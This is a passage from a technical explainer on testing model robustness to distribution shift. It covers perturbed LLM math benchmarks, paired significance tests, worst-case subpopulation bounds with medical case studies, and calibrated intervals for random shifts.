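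All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is more recent than the original study. Even in 2024, the stronger models in that study scored little or no lower when the numbers in the questions were changed. GPT-4o, for example, scored 95 on the originals and 94.9 on the variants.

### Sentences that should not matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues got much larger drops in scores by adding a sentence that should not affect the answer. In one example, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted the five. Phi-3-mini's score fell from 85 on the original questions to 18 on the altered ones, GPT-4o's from 95 to 63.1, and o1-preview's from 96 to 77.4. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop was statistically significant for every model.

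It is unclear whether the added sentences were really irrelevant. One question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful reader might think the question is about the items left after it. If so, the added sentence has changed the correct answer, or at least made it debatable, and the fall in accuracy is weak evidence about robustness.

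An informal rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in March 2026 supports this objection. The original added sentences were not public, so a language model wrote new ones, and a second model judged whether they were irrelevant. Across all 945 usable questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 questions whose added sentences the second model judged irrelevant, accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points, and none of the falls differed significantly from zero.

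This is suggestive but not conclusive. With 117 questions and an accuracy of 95%, a score has a standard error of 2 points, so a modest fall could go unnoticed. The choice of judge also mattered, since one model kept 12% of the questions and another kept 36%. A sentence that confuses the model being tested is also likely to confuse the model acting as judge, so the filter may have removed some sentences that people would find plainly irrelevant, along with the ambiguous ones. Human judges would avoid this problem.

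### Changing one thing at a time

A tester who wants to know whether names matter should change only the names and compare each question with its own variant. Suppose she does this with 200 questions, and the model answers 170 of the originals correctly but only 162 of the variants. It gets 14 questions right only in the original and 6 only in the variant.

If names don't matter, each of these 20 changes was equally likely to go in either direction. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time, so the fall of 4 points isn't significant. This calculation is *McNemar's test*, which ignores the 180 questions with the same result in both versions because they don't show a change in either direction. The fall has a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.8 if the tester had used two unrelated sets of 200 questions.

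The tester needs to choose new numbers more carefully than new names. To find out whether a model depends on the particular numbers in a question it has seen before, she should draw new values with as many digits as the old ones. If the old values are round, the new ones should be too, because people who write questions tend to choose numbers that work out neatly. She can test longer numbers separately.

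*GSM-SEM* (2026) describes another way to hold the arithmetic constant. It changes the people, objects and relationships in a question but keeps the original calculations and answer, and roughly the original difficulty. Larger numbers therefore can't explain a fall in accuracy. But a model that had memorized the original answer might still benefit, so testers who suspect memorization also need variants with new answers of similar size.

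### Repeating the unchanged question

Prediction noise can change a model's results even when the prompt stays the same, so 20 changed results out of 200 don't by themselves show that the model reacts to names. If a model gets each question right with a probability of 0.9, two runs of the same prompts will disagree on average on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of the questions, which is 36 out of 200. The tester therefore also has to run the unchanged questions twice. If 18 results change between those two runs, the new names have added almost no changes beyond the noise.

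Mirzadeh and colleagues mostly avoided this randomness by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. They couldn't use it for o1-mini and o1-preview, whose answers to the same prompt changed between runs. For these two models, part of the variation between sets would have appeared even if the sets had been identical.

Greedy decoding also makes the results harder to interpret. If two answers are almost equally likely, any tiny change to the question, such as a new name, can switch the model's answer. The tester can compare the effect of new names with that of a trivial change, such as an extra blank line. If both change about the same number of results, the model is unstable on those questions, but not because of the names.

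An average can also hide effects that cancel out. New names might make some questions easier and others harder, for example if a model tends to confuse two similar names. To detect this, the tester can run both versions of each question ten times, square the difference in the number of right answers, and add up the squares over all the questions. A permutation test that shuffles each question's 20 runs between its two versions then gives a valid p-value if the runs are independent.

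### Checking that the meaning is the same

None of these tests can show whether a wrong answer came from a fragile model or a faulty question. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed ten random variants of each template by hand, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. If five of a template's 50 variants were faulty, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 31% of the time. The second check would catch questions with a wrong official answer, because hardly any model would match it, but would miss ambiguous questions for which some models still gave the official answer.

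A stronger check is to have people solve a random selection of originals and variants without telling them which is which. If they also do worse on the variants, the variants are harder, and fragility does not explain all of the drop in the models' scores. If they disagree about the answer to a variant, the tester should rewrite or remove that variant before looking at any model's score.

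## Judging robustness by the worst plausible shift

GSM-Symbolic specifies how its new questions differ from the old ones. An analyst with one test set and no knowledge of where future inputs will come from can't specify the shift, but she can ask how badly a model would do if the inputs changed by up to a stated amount. She defines a set of distributions around her data and reports the model's worst performance on any of them. The result shows how much a shift of up to that size could hurt performance, but not whether a shift has happened.

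### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use the set of all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the data. Let Z be the attributes that define a subpopulation, such as age or region, and let μ(z) be the model's average loss on records with attributes z. (A loss is a score for which lower is better, such as the error rate.) The worst-case loss is

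W(α) = max over Q of E_Q[μ(Z)],

where Q runs over those subpopulations and E_Q is the average over Q. The analyst doesn't have to search through them all. She ranks the records by μ(Z) and averages over the riskiest share α. In terms of density-ratio weights, no weight may exceed 1/α, so with α = 0.2 no kind of record becomes more than five times as common.

The worst-case error rate depends heavily on what Z contains. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate and α = 0.2. If Z includes the correct answers, the analyst can put every error into the worst fifth, which then has an error rate of 0.10/0.20, or 50%. If only the inputs may shift, she has to pick records by their inputs alone. If the model fails on 25% of the riskiest fifth of inputs and 6.25% of the rest, the worst-case error rate is 25%.

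For right-or-wrong scores, the 50% figure adds no information to the average error rate. It is always that rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%, so it ranks models the same way. It also allows the relation between inputs and answers to change, because the worst fifth can include the patients whom the model misdiagnosed and leave out identical patients whom it diagnosed correctly.

Even the 25% figure requires a fairly coarse description of the inputs. If each photograph has one correct label and the model always gives it the same answer, the photograph determines whether the model errs. An analyst who could select individual photographs would therefore get 50% again.

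The calculation can also start from the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest share of inputs at which the worst-case loss stays within that limit. Li and colleagues call this share a *certificate of robustness*. If the highest acceptable error rate in the example is 16%, the certificate is about 38%, assuming the risk is even within the riskiest fifth and within the rest. New inputs that resembled a particular 38% of the old ones would therefore lower the score from 90 to 84.

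In one application, Li and colleagues examined models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from the records of 4,788 patients. They let every recorded feature define subpopulations. On the worst 5%, the loss was up to six times the average. Linear regression did about as well there as three other models, two of them far more complex, so its simplicity didn't seem to make it less robust.

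### Choosing what may change

Many real shifts affect only one step in the process. Doctors at a new hospital may order more blood tests for the same kinds of patients. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the user specify such a change. The user names fixed variables F, whose distribution stays the same, and changeable variables C. The remaining variables R keep their relation to both. The joint distribution is then

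P(F) · P(C | F) · P(R | C, F),

and only the middle factor may change. To enforce this, the method takes the same share α from every kind of patient described by F.

An invented example shows the effect. A diagnostic model has an average error rate of 10%, and doctors test one patient in five.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Younger, not tested | 40% | 4% |
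| Younger, tested | 10% | 14% |
| Older, not tested | 40% | 10% |
| Older, tested | 10% | 30% |

If both age and testing may change, the worst 40% contains all the tested patients and half of the older untested ones. Its error rate is 16%, partly because three quarters of its patients are older, compared with half in the full data. If the age distribution is fixed, the worst 40% contains equal numbers of younger and older patients, half of them tested, and its error rate is 14.5%. The 14.5% figure is the relevant one if doctors test more of the same patients.

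With many variables, nobody knows the error rate for each kind of record, so the method has to estimate it:

1. Divide the records into several parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, train a model to predict the loss from F and C, and a second model to find the threshold that the riskiest share α exceeds for each value of F.
3. Use both to select the worst records in the part set aside.
4. Average the predicted losses there, and correct the result by the difference between actual and predicted losses on the selected records.
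5. Repeat with each part in turn and average the results.

If exactly a share α of the records is selected at each value of F, the estimate equals the average actual loss on the selected records. Statisticians call such an estimator *debiased* because small errors in the trained models largely cancel. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N records even if the trained models' errors shrink more slowly, and that the usual 95% confidence intervals are valid in large samples.

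Li and colleagues dispute this, arguing that the proof is wrong because the method treats the threshold as a separate estimate without properly correcting for errors in it. Their version recomputes the threshold in the main formula on the records set aside. The practical difference may be small. When no variables are fixed, a small error in the threshold changes the expected estimate in proportion to 1 − (share of records above the threshold)/α, which is zero at the true threshold. An analyst can check the intervals on simulated data with a known worst case.

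### Two hospitals with different testing habits

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model for diagnosing sepsis. Their data covered 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, and they used 10,000 patients for the evaluation. They held the patients' demographics and sepsis status fixed and let decisions to order a lab test change.

A second hospital had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. In the first hospital's data, the worst subsample with a 23% ordering rate made up 39% of the patients. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for this subsample and well inside the estimate's 95% interval.

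This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one pair of hospitals, and the team needed the second hospital's ordering rate to arrive at 39%. Accuracy can also hide failures here, because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis and the method held that share fixed. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right for 97.9% of patients in every subsample and would look perfectly robust. It would score badly under a loss that counts missed cases more heavily.

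In the smaller worst-case subsamples, having sepsis and receiving the test were less closely related, so the model is likely to lose accuracy at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. On every subsample, the model still did significantly better than qSOFA, a simple score that doctors already use, even though the subsamples were selected for the model's poor performance.

### Separate bounds for noise and for shift

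Drummond, in *Making Evaluation Robust but Robust to What?*, earlier proposed reporting two sets of bounds around a model's score, one for sampling variation and one for changes in the population. His example is the diagnosis of heart attacks. A heart attack causes its symptoms, so the relation between them should stay the same. Risk factors such as age, smoking and obesity come before the heart attack, and their prevalence changes over time. He suggests resampling the data with different shares of these risk factors to see how much the score changes.

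In the invented example above, the error rate is 6% for younger patients and 14% for older ones. If the share of older patients could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the average error rate could be anywhere from 9.2% to 10.8%. With 1,000 patients, sampling noise gives a wider 95% interval, from 8.1% to 11.9%. With 10,000 patients, that interval narrows to between 9.4% and 10.6%, but the range due to the change in age stays the same.

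Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann combine the two sources of uncertainty in a single interval. For the average of n independent, normally distributed measurements with a standard deviation of 1, it is

average ± (1.96/√n + √(2δ)),

where δ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence that the analyst allows between the source and the target. With δ = 0.005, the second term is 0.1. The margin is 0.30 with 100 records and 0.12 with 10,000, and it never falls below 0.10.

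### The worst group is partly bad luck

Sampling noise also tends to make the worst of many groups look worse than it is. Suppose the true error rate is 10% in each of 20 groups, and the test has 50 records from each. On average, the highest observed error rate will be about 18.5% and the lowest about 3%, so an analyst who reports the worst group will nearly always find fragility that isn't there. Even with 500 records per group, the highest would average about 12.6%.

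*Sample splitting* removes this bias. The analyst uses half of each group's records to choose the worst group and the other half to measure its error rate. Chance errors in the first half don't affect the second, so the expected result is 10%. She can then swap the halves and average the two results, which statisticians call *cross-fitting*. The methods by Subbaswamy and by Li and their colleagues both use cross-fitting, but with several parts instead of two halves. As in a classifier two-sample test, the split has to keep all the records from a cluster together.

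Splitting the data matters even more when a flexible model chooses the subpopulation. If the model chose it using the same records on which the error rate is measured, it could memorize which records the classifier got wrong. The measured error rate for the worst fifth would then be 50%, even if the errors were completely unpredictable.

Splitting the data makes the estimate less precise. With 25 records in the second half, the measured error rate has a standard error of 6 percentage points. The analyst may also pick the wrong group from the first half. If one group has a true error rate of 20% and the other 19 have 10%, the analyst picks the worst group only about 38% of the time, and the error rate measured in the second half averages about 14%. This estimate is unbiased for the chosen group but tends to understate the worst group's error rate.

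Smaller subpopulations also need more data. Estimating the loss in the worst fifth takes about five times as many records as estimating an average of the same variability, because only a fifth of the records fall in that group. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that no estimator can avoid this factor of 1/α in the least favorable cases. Five percent of the 4,788 warfarin patients is about 240 people. Subbaswamy and colleagues also warn that with small subsamples, the model that predicts the loss may smooth over rare, high-loss cases and understate the worst-case loss.

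An analyst with few records per group can use data from the other groups to improve each group's estimate. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) divides the error of a group's score into bias and variance. A group's own score over 50 records has no bias but high variance, while the average over all 1,000 records has low variance but is biased for any group that differs from the rest. A weighted mix of the two is often more accurate than either. In the example with 20 identical groups, the scores differ no more than expected by chance, so the overall average would get nearly all the weight, pulling the 18.5% back towards 10%. The mix would also pull down the score of a group that really was worse. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) instead generates synthetic test records, and in its experiments the largest errors in subgroup scores were smaller than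 with the real test data alone.

### Would the worst case ever happen?

The main objection is that real shifts are rarely concentrated on a model's weak points. In the earlier example with a million kinds of input, almost any random half left the model's accuracy near 90%, while the worst half lowered it to 80%. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) tested worst-case intervals on 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated 25 social-science experiments. They tried to predict the result at one site from the data at another. The intervals covered the actual results often enough but were too wide, even though the researchers had used data to set the size of the allowed shift, a step they call unrealistic in practice.

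Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann also warn that almost no finding holds under arbitrary shifts. For instance, an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations could vanish under a divergence of only 0.005, however many records support it. Drummond similarly argues that most classifiers would do badly if every attribute could change a great deal, so he considers unnecessarily harsh tests counterproductive.

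A poor worst-case result may also mean that a group's outcomes are hard to predict, not that the model is flawed. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) notes that patient groups differ in how well any model could predict their outcomes. None of the training methods it compared consistently improved worst-case performance over standard training on all the data.

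One reply is that a worst-case test is useful mainly when the model passes. If the error rate is acceptable in the worst fifth, it is acceptable under every shift in the set, so the analyst doesn't need to know which shift will occur. If the model fails, she knows only that some shift in the set would be harmful, and she still has to judge whether that shift is plausible. Even a pass applies only to the kinds of records in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that records from an emergency department can't show how a model would perform in intensive care.

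Another reply is to make the set of shifts more realistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) considers only changes that a few parameters can describe, aiming to include the expected shifts without being too conservative. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) gives an example in which a set that allows any change has to be very large to contain the actual target, and its recommendations become more cautious as the shift grows. In the same example, a method that uses the structure of the shift becomes less cautious.

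Li and colleagues also have evidence that worst-case results can predict which model will stay accurate when the data shift. They compared four neural networks that classify land use in satellite images. On images from 2003 to 2013, three had the same accuracy and the fourth was slightly less accurate.

| Network | Average loss, earlier images | Accuracy, earlier images | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
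| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% |

An analyst who picked the network with the lowest average loss would have chosen DenseNet IRM, which was the least accurate on later images. CLIP WiSE-FT had by far the lowest worst-case loss on the earlier images and was the most accurate on the later ones. However, the test covers only four networks and one real shift, and the team had included CLIP WiSE-FT because similar networks had already proved robust elsewhere.

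### Choosing the size of the set

The size of the set is still a guess about the data-generating process, which the analyst doesn't know. A certificate postpones the guess, because someone still has to decide whether 38% is good enough. Li and colleagues suggest basing the size on the smallest group the model must serve. For warfarin, they used the least common racial group among patients aged 50 or over, which made up 5% of the data. This guarantees good performance for groups of that size, but it doesn't show how far a new hospital's patients might differ.

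*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) studies methods that train a model for the worst case within a chosen set of possible target distributions. If the set is too small, it leaves out the actual target and the worst-case guarantee doesn't apply. If it is much too large, it includes the target, but the model performs worse because it also protects against shifts that don't occur.

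*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that the size is often chosen arbitrarily in practice, and tries to choose it from data by imitating a shift within the training set. It orders the records of each group so that similar ones are close together, holds out the first fifth and then the last fifth, and keeps the size that gives the best accuracy for minority groups. The held-out records differ from the rest, but a future shift may be of a different kind or size.

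Other methods rely on past changes. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses historical data or experts to estimate how likely each feature is to stay within a given range. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the size of the ambiguity set at a high quantile of earlier forecast errors, with separate penalties to keep the set from becoming too large or too small. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann suggest measuring the divergence between existing datasets, for example from different countries if the conclusion has to hold across countries.

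All these methods need examples of the kind of shift that matters, and an analyst often has few. Suppose she measures how large a set must be to cover each of ten hospitals, starting from the same reference data, and uses the largest size. Her set will cover an eleventh hospital from the same population about 91% of the time, by the same reasoning as in the earlier test of one new hospital against ten old ones. She needs 19 hospitals to reach 95%.

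A few records from the target can replace some of this history. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on planning for robots and other autonomous systems, states that the size of a shift is unknowable without prior knowledge, but gives ways to estimate it from a small amount of test data. Jin and colleagues found that even inputs without outcomes can help. In their 680 studies, the measured covariate shift was often an upper bound on the conditional shift when both were on a standardized scale. They limit this finding to attempts to repeat the same study under similar conditions. It may not hold if one study recruits students and the next recruits only middle-aged people.

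Sampling noise can also distort the size chosen for the ambiguity set. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) picks the size by checking how often the guarantee holds on batches of data, and notes that covering the average of a finite batch is different from covering the true average. If a model's true error rate is 10% and each batch has 50 records, the batch error rates have a standard deviation of 4.2 points even if nothing has shifted. A set large enough to cover most of these batches would allow for a shift that never happened. With 5,000 independent records per batch, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 points, and most of the variation between batches reflects real shifts.

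## Judging robustness by treating shifts as random

A worst-case interval allows for a shift in whatever direction hurts the model most. But many real differences between a dataset and its population have nothing to do with the model. For example, the volunteers might be a little older than average, one laboratory might use a different screen, or it might rain in the week of the study. An analyst can treat the combined effect of such accidents as a second kind of random error. She can then estimate the total error from shift and sampling noise without labeling each difference as one or the other.

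Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Calibrated inference*, call this second kind of error *distributional uncertainty*. The journal version gives the example of a medical trial in 2022 that another team repeats later. By then, the flu season, the local population and many other conditions will have changed. Each change has a cause, but there are too many changes to measure, and nobody can work out their combined effect.

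### A randomly changed population

In the model, the data arise in two stages. First, the target distribution changes at random, so that some kinds of record become a little more common and others a little rarer. Then the analyst draws n independent records from the changed distribution. The error in her average has two parts:

sample average − target average = (sample average − changed average) + (changed average − target average).

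The first part is sampling noise and the second is shift. To describe the shift, Jeong and Rothenhäusler divide the target distribution into m equally likely pieces. They multiply the probability of each piece by an independent random weight W, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Let ψ(D) be any measurement on a record D, such as a user's age or whether the model answered correctly. In large samples, the average of ψ over n records then has variance

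(δ²/n) · Var(ψ(D)), with δ² = 1 + r · Var(W)/E[W]².

Without δ², this is the ordinary sampling variance. The 1 in δ² stands for sampling noise, and the other term stands for the shift. The ratio r is n/m, the number of records per piece. With few pieces, the random changes don't average out, so the shift matters more. Var(W)/E[W]² measures how unequal the weights are. With 1,000 records, 333 pieces and weights whose standard deviation equals their mean, δ² is about 1 + 3 = 4.

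The factor δ is the same for every measurement, so an analyst can estimate it from measurements whose true averages she knows and apply it to one whose true average she doesn't.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove that this follows from a symmetry assumption. Suppose 20% of the population is over 60 and 20% lives in villages. Under the assumption, the share of people over 60 is neither more nor less likely to change by a given amount than the share of villagers, in the sense that both changes have the same variance. The same must hold for any two events with equal probability, and very rare events may change only slightly. Then

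δ² = 1 + (n − 1) · δ²_dist,

where δ_dist is the typical distance by which the shift moves an average, in standard deviations of the measurement. This is the formula for the design effect, with the whole dataset as a single group and δ²_dist as the correlation between two records. The two ideas overlap in practice. If 1,000 records come from a random panel of 333 people and nobody stored the names, the repeated people also give a δ² of about 4.

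All the records in a dataset share the same shift, so an analyst cannot detect it from that dataset alone. Jeong and Rothenhäusler point out that even an unlimited number of records would not show whether the distribution had changed. The analyst needs some knowledge from outside the data.

### Ten averages that a census supplies

Suppose a developer tests a model with 1,000 users and it answers 84% of them correctly. She wants to know its accuracy in the general population. A census gives the population averages of ten background variables, which for simplicity are uncorrelated. For each one, she calculates a standardized deviation,

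z = (sample average − population average)/(σ/√n),

where σ is the variable's standard deviation. If the users are 41 years old on average, the population is 40 and σ is 15 years, then z is 1/(15/√1000), or 2.1. The ten values are

2.1, −1.3, 2.6, −0.4, 3.3, −2.2, 0.9, −1.8, 2.5, −1.0.

With sampling noise alone, the squares would average about 1. They average 4, which chance would produce less than once in 50,000 samples. Her estimate of δ² is therefore 4, with sampling noise accounting for 1 unit of the variance and the shift for 3. Since δ is 2, her intervals have to be twice as wide, and the margin around the 84% grows from ±2.3 points to ±4.5.

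Ten variables give only a rough estimate of δ. If the model is right, the data are compatible with any value from about 1.4 to 3.5. She can allow for this by replacing the usual 1.96 with 2.23, the corresponding value of the t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which widens the margin to ±5.2 points. The estimate would be even rougher if the variables were correlated, because variables such as age and retirement provide nearly the same evidence.

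A δ² of 4 with 1,000 records means δ_dist is about 0.055. The table shows how a shift of that size affects the margin at other sample sizes, if she knows δ_dist exactly.

| Users | Margin for sampling noise alone (points) | Margin for noise and shift (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | ±7.2 | ±8.2 |
| 1,000 | ±2.3 | ±4.5 |
| 10,000 | ±0.7 | ±4.0 |
| 100,000 | ±0.2 | ±3.9 |

With 100 users she could almost ignore the shift. Beyond 1,000, recruiting more users in the same way would hardly help, but recruiting them through several unrelated channels would help because the accidental shifts would partly cancel. Jeong and Rothenhäusler's proof that averages follow a normal distribution covers only the case where the two sources of error are of similar size. They believe the method is also useful when the shift is much larger, but leave the proof to later work.

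A model scores 90 on an old test and 84 on a new one, each with 1,000 questions. If sampling noise is the only source of error, the gap is 4.0 standard errors. If each test also has its own random shift with δ = 2, the same calculation gives a gap of only 2.0 standard errors. That is below the cutoff of 2.23, so the drop is within the range that many small accidents could produce.

This example lets the relation between inputs and answers shift along with the inputs. Under pure covariate shift, only differences in accuracy between kinds of input can move the score. Jeong and Rothenhäusler outline a version of the random-shift model for this case, in which the shift term uses the variance of the expected score across inputs. For the model that gets 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, on a test with 80% easy questions, the variance of a single score is 0.09, but the variance between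 easy and hard questions is only 0.01. A shift that would otherwise add three times the sampling variance now adds a third of it, and the intervals widen by 15% instead of 100%. If "easy" and "hard" describe the questions too coarsely, the true widening is somewhere between those two figures.

Health researchers calibrate their results in a similar way. OHDSI's *EmpiricalCalibration* software package uses *negative controls*, which are questions where the true answer is known to be "no effect". For example, an analyst might check whether a blood-pressure drug appears to cause injuries that it can't cause. The spread of these false effects reflects both random and systematic error, and the package uses it to correct the p-value for the effect of interest. Someone who tests models could do the same with pairs of past test batches that had no important changes between them. If the squared gaps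 between those batches averaged four times their sampling variance, she would have an estimate of δ² without a census.

### Estimates that should agree

When the analyst doesn't know any true values, she may still know that several estimates should be equal. Economists often estimate the effect of one variable on another with several regressions, each controlling for different background variables. If all the sets of controls are valid, the regressions estimate the same number, so their results should differ only because of noise and shift.

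Suppose five uncorrelated estimates of an effect are 2.0, 2.6, 1.7, 3.1 and 2.6, each with an ordinary standard error of 0.2. Their average is 2.4, with a margin of ±0.18 if sampling noise is the only source of error. But the variance of the estimates is 0.305, compared with the 0.04 expected from sampling noise alone, so δ² is about 7.6. Jeong and Rothenhäusler calculate the standard error of the average from the observed variance, which gives √(0.305/5), or 0.25. Using the t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, the margin is then ±0.69. If the estimates have unequal precision, their method gives more weight to the precise ones, and if the estimates are correlated, it first converts them into uncorrelated combinations.

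The method works best with estimates that can go wrong in different ways. Twenty nearly identical regressions will give similar results whether or not the data are sound, and converting them to uncorrelated combinations becomes unstable. If some of the regressions estimate different quantities, the intervals become too wide. This is safer than intervals that are too narrow, but it can make a sound dataset look badly shifted.

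Jeong and Rothenhäusler simulated data with five background variables and estimated one effect with eight valid regressions. They tried sample sizes from 200 to 1,000 and several strengths of shift, with 1,000 repetitions of each. In one set of simulations, δ² ranged from about 1.4 at the weakest shift to about 11 at the strongest. According to the variance formula, an ordinary 95% interval would contain the true effect about 90% of the time at the weakest shift and about 45% at the strongest. The calibrated intervals did much better than the ordinary ones, especially with many records and a strong shift. When one of the eight regressions left out a necessary control, the method overestimated δ and the intervals covered the true effect more than 95% of the time.

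Their data example ranks seven factors, such as extra lessons or the mother's education, by their effect on the final grades of 649 students at two Portuguese schools. Jeong and Rothenhäusler split the students at random into two halves 500 times and compared the two halves' rankings. When each ranking came from a single regression, chosen at random from 20, the same factor came first in both halves 9% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. When each ranking came from the combined estimate from all 20 regressions, this rose to 24%.

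This is an improvement, but the top factor still changed three times out of four. We also learn little about shift from the example, because two random halves of one dataset differ only by sampling noise. Averaging 20 regressions would probably have made the ranking more stable without any model of shift.

### Predicting the hidden shift from the visible one

An analyst who has only the inputs from a new place can measure covariate shift but not conditional shift. If shifts are random and have no preferred direction, the size of the covariate shift should be a guide to the size of the conditional shift. Jin and colleagues tested this on their 680 repeated social-science studies.

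Jin and colleagues used data from two projects. In Pipeline, 29 groups of participants took part in experiments on ten hypotheses about moral judgment. The project's leader invited laboratories where the original results were expected to hold. In Many Labs 1, 36 sites volunteered to repeat well-known experiments, such as one on whether people choose differently when a question mentions losses instead of gains. To predict one site's result from another's, Jin and colleagues used full data from the source site but only background variables, such as age, gender and political views, from the target site.

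They first tried the standard assumptions. Intervals that assumed no shift contained the target's result too rarely, so the sites differed by more than sampling noise. Intervals computed after reweighting the source to match the target's background variables also missed too often, sometimes more often than the unadjusted ones, because they understated the remaining uncertainty.

Jin and colleagues then measured both shifts on a standardized scale. For covariate shift, they took the difference between the two sites' averages on each background variable, in standard deviations, and calculated the root mean square over all L variables:

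√[(1/L) · Σ (target average − source average)²/variance].

To measure conditional shift, they divided the difference left after reweighting by the standard deviation of the part of individual results that the background variables don't explain. In most pairs of sites, the conditional shift was smaller than the covariate shift. Both shifts tended to be larger in pairs with one site outside the United States than in pairs within it. Pairs with larger covariate shift also tended to have larger conditional shift.

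The pattern disappears without the standardization. Suppose background variables explain 10% of the variance in results. The explained part then has a standard deviation of 0.32 and the unexplained part 0.95. If a shift moves each part by a tenth of its own standard deviation, the unexplained part contributes three times as much to the gap. So a changed relation can explain most of a gap, as Liu and colleagues found for tabular data, even if the conditional shift is no stronger than the covariate shift.

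The random-shift model offers an explanation. The result of an experiment depends on the participants' measured traits, their unmeasured traits and the treatment. Chance differences in recruitment can change the mix of traits, but not the share of participants who get the treatment, which the experimenters fix. The result should therefore shift no more than the traits do on the standardized scale.

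This argument is about typical sizes and doesn't give a firm limit. With many background variables, the covariate measure settles close to its typical value, while the conditional shift is still a single random draw. Under the model, the conditional shift is then guaranteed to stay below the covariate shift only about 68% of the time. It stayed below more often in the two projects, but that doesn't follow from the theory.

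### Coverage and width

The finding leads to a simple prediction interval:

reweighted estimate ± covariate shift × unexplained standard deviation.

Suppose a model's reweighted score for a new group of users is 88, the unexplained standard deviation of its scores is 30 points, and the background variables differ by 0.1 standard deviations. Multiplying 30 by 0.1 gives an interval of 88 ± 3 points. Jin and colleagues suggest multiplying the covariate shift by about 0.75 times the normal value for the chosen confidence level. At 95% this factor is 1.47, which widens the margin to ±4.4. A more cautious reading of the random-shift model uses a factor of 1.96, which gives ±5.9. Their evidence comes from experiments on people, so an analyst who applies the rule to model scores should check it on past data first.

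They also tried a version that learns the ratio of the two shifts from other experiments. The table compares the intervals, all with a target of 95%.

| Assumption about the new site | How often the interval contained the site's result | Width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shift | Too rarely | Too narrow |
| Covariate shift only | Too rarely | Too narrow |
| Worst-case conditional shift | Often enough | By far the widest |
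| Conditional shift no larger than covariate shift | Often enough for most hypotheses | Much narrower than the worst case |
| Ratio of the shifts learned from other experiments | Close to 95% | Much narrower than the worst case, and close to the ideal |

The "ideal" interval uses the true ratios for all pairs of sites, which nobody would have in practice. The learned ratio also worked when both the sites and the hypotheses were new, the hardest case and the closest to real use.

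The comparison is slightly unfair to the worst-case method. Jin and colleagues made its set large enough to cover 99% of the observed conditional shifts, which accounts for some of the extra width. The 680 studies also provide less evidence than 680 independent studies would, because all 15 of the Many Labs experiments ran at the same 36 sites, so an unusual site affects the results for every hypothesis. If sites are the sampling unit, the project provides 36 observations.

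### Shifts that have a direction

Everything so far depends on assuming that shifts have no preferred direction. Jin and colleagues think this assumption suits studies in which people try to keep conditions the same and fail in many small ways. In their data, the ratios of the two shifts roughly followed a normal distribution, as they would if the shifts were random. Jeong and Rothenhäusler still call the assumption strong, though weaker than the usual assumption of no shift.

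The ten background variables allow a partial check of the assumption that the shift is random. In the example, the deviations were spread over most of the variables. Suppose instead that the squared deviation for age is 31 and the other nine average 1. The overall average is still 4, so the formula still gives δ = 2. But random shifts would concentrate this much of the total in one of ten variables only about once in 300 datasets. A more likely explanation is that recruitment favored one age group.

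Doubling every interval would then be a mistake. A measurement unrelated to age hasn't shifted, so its interval would be twice as wide as necessary. A measurement with a correlation of 0.8 with age has probably moved by about 4.5 standard errors, which puts the true value outside even the doubled interval. The analyst should first correct for age by reweighting and then estimate δ from the other nine variables, which here gives about 1. Jeong and Rothenhäusler intend their method as an allowance for the errors that remain after such corrections. Jin and colleagues suggest that future models combine a large, deliberate covariate shift with small random ones.

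A missing group of users can also show up as a change too large to be explained by a random shift. Suppose 10% of the target population writes in Spanish, but the test includes no Spanish speakers. With δ_dist at 0.055, a random shift would typically move a 10% share by about 1.6 points. The fall to zero is a change of 10 points, about six times as large.

Some shifts leave the background variables unchanged. Suppose an adversary replaces 10% of the inputs in a test of 1,000 with ones that the model gets wrong, and matches them to the originals on all ten variables. The model's score falls from 90 to 81. The squared deviations still average about 1, so the analyst concludes that there was no shift and reports 81 ± 2.4 points, far from the true 90. A developer who deletes the questions that a model failed causes the same problem, but raises the score. In both cases someone chose the records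 by looking at the model's mistakes, which the analyst can discover only by finding out who selected the records and how.
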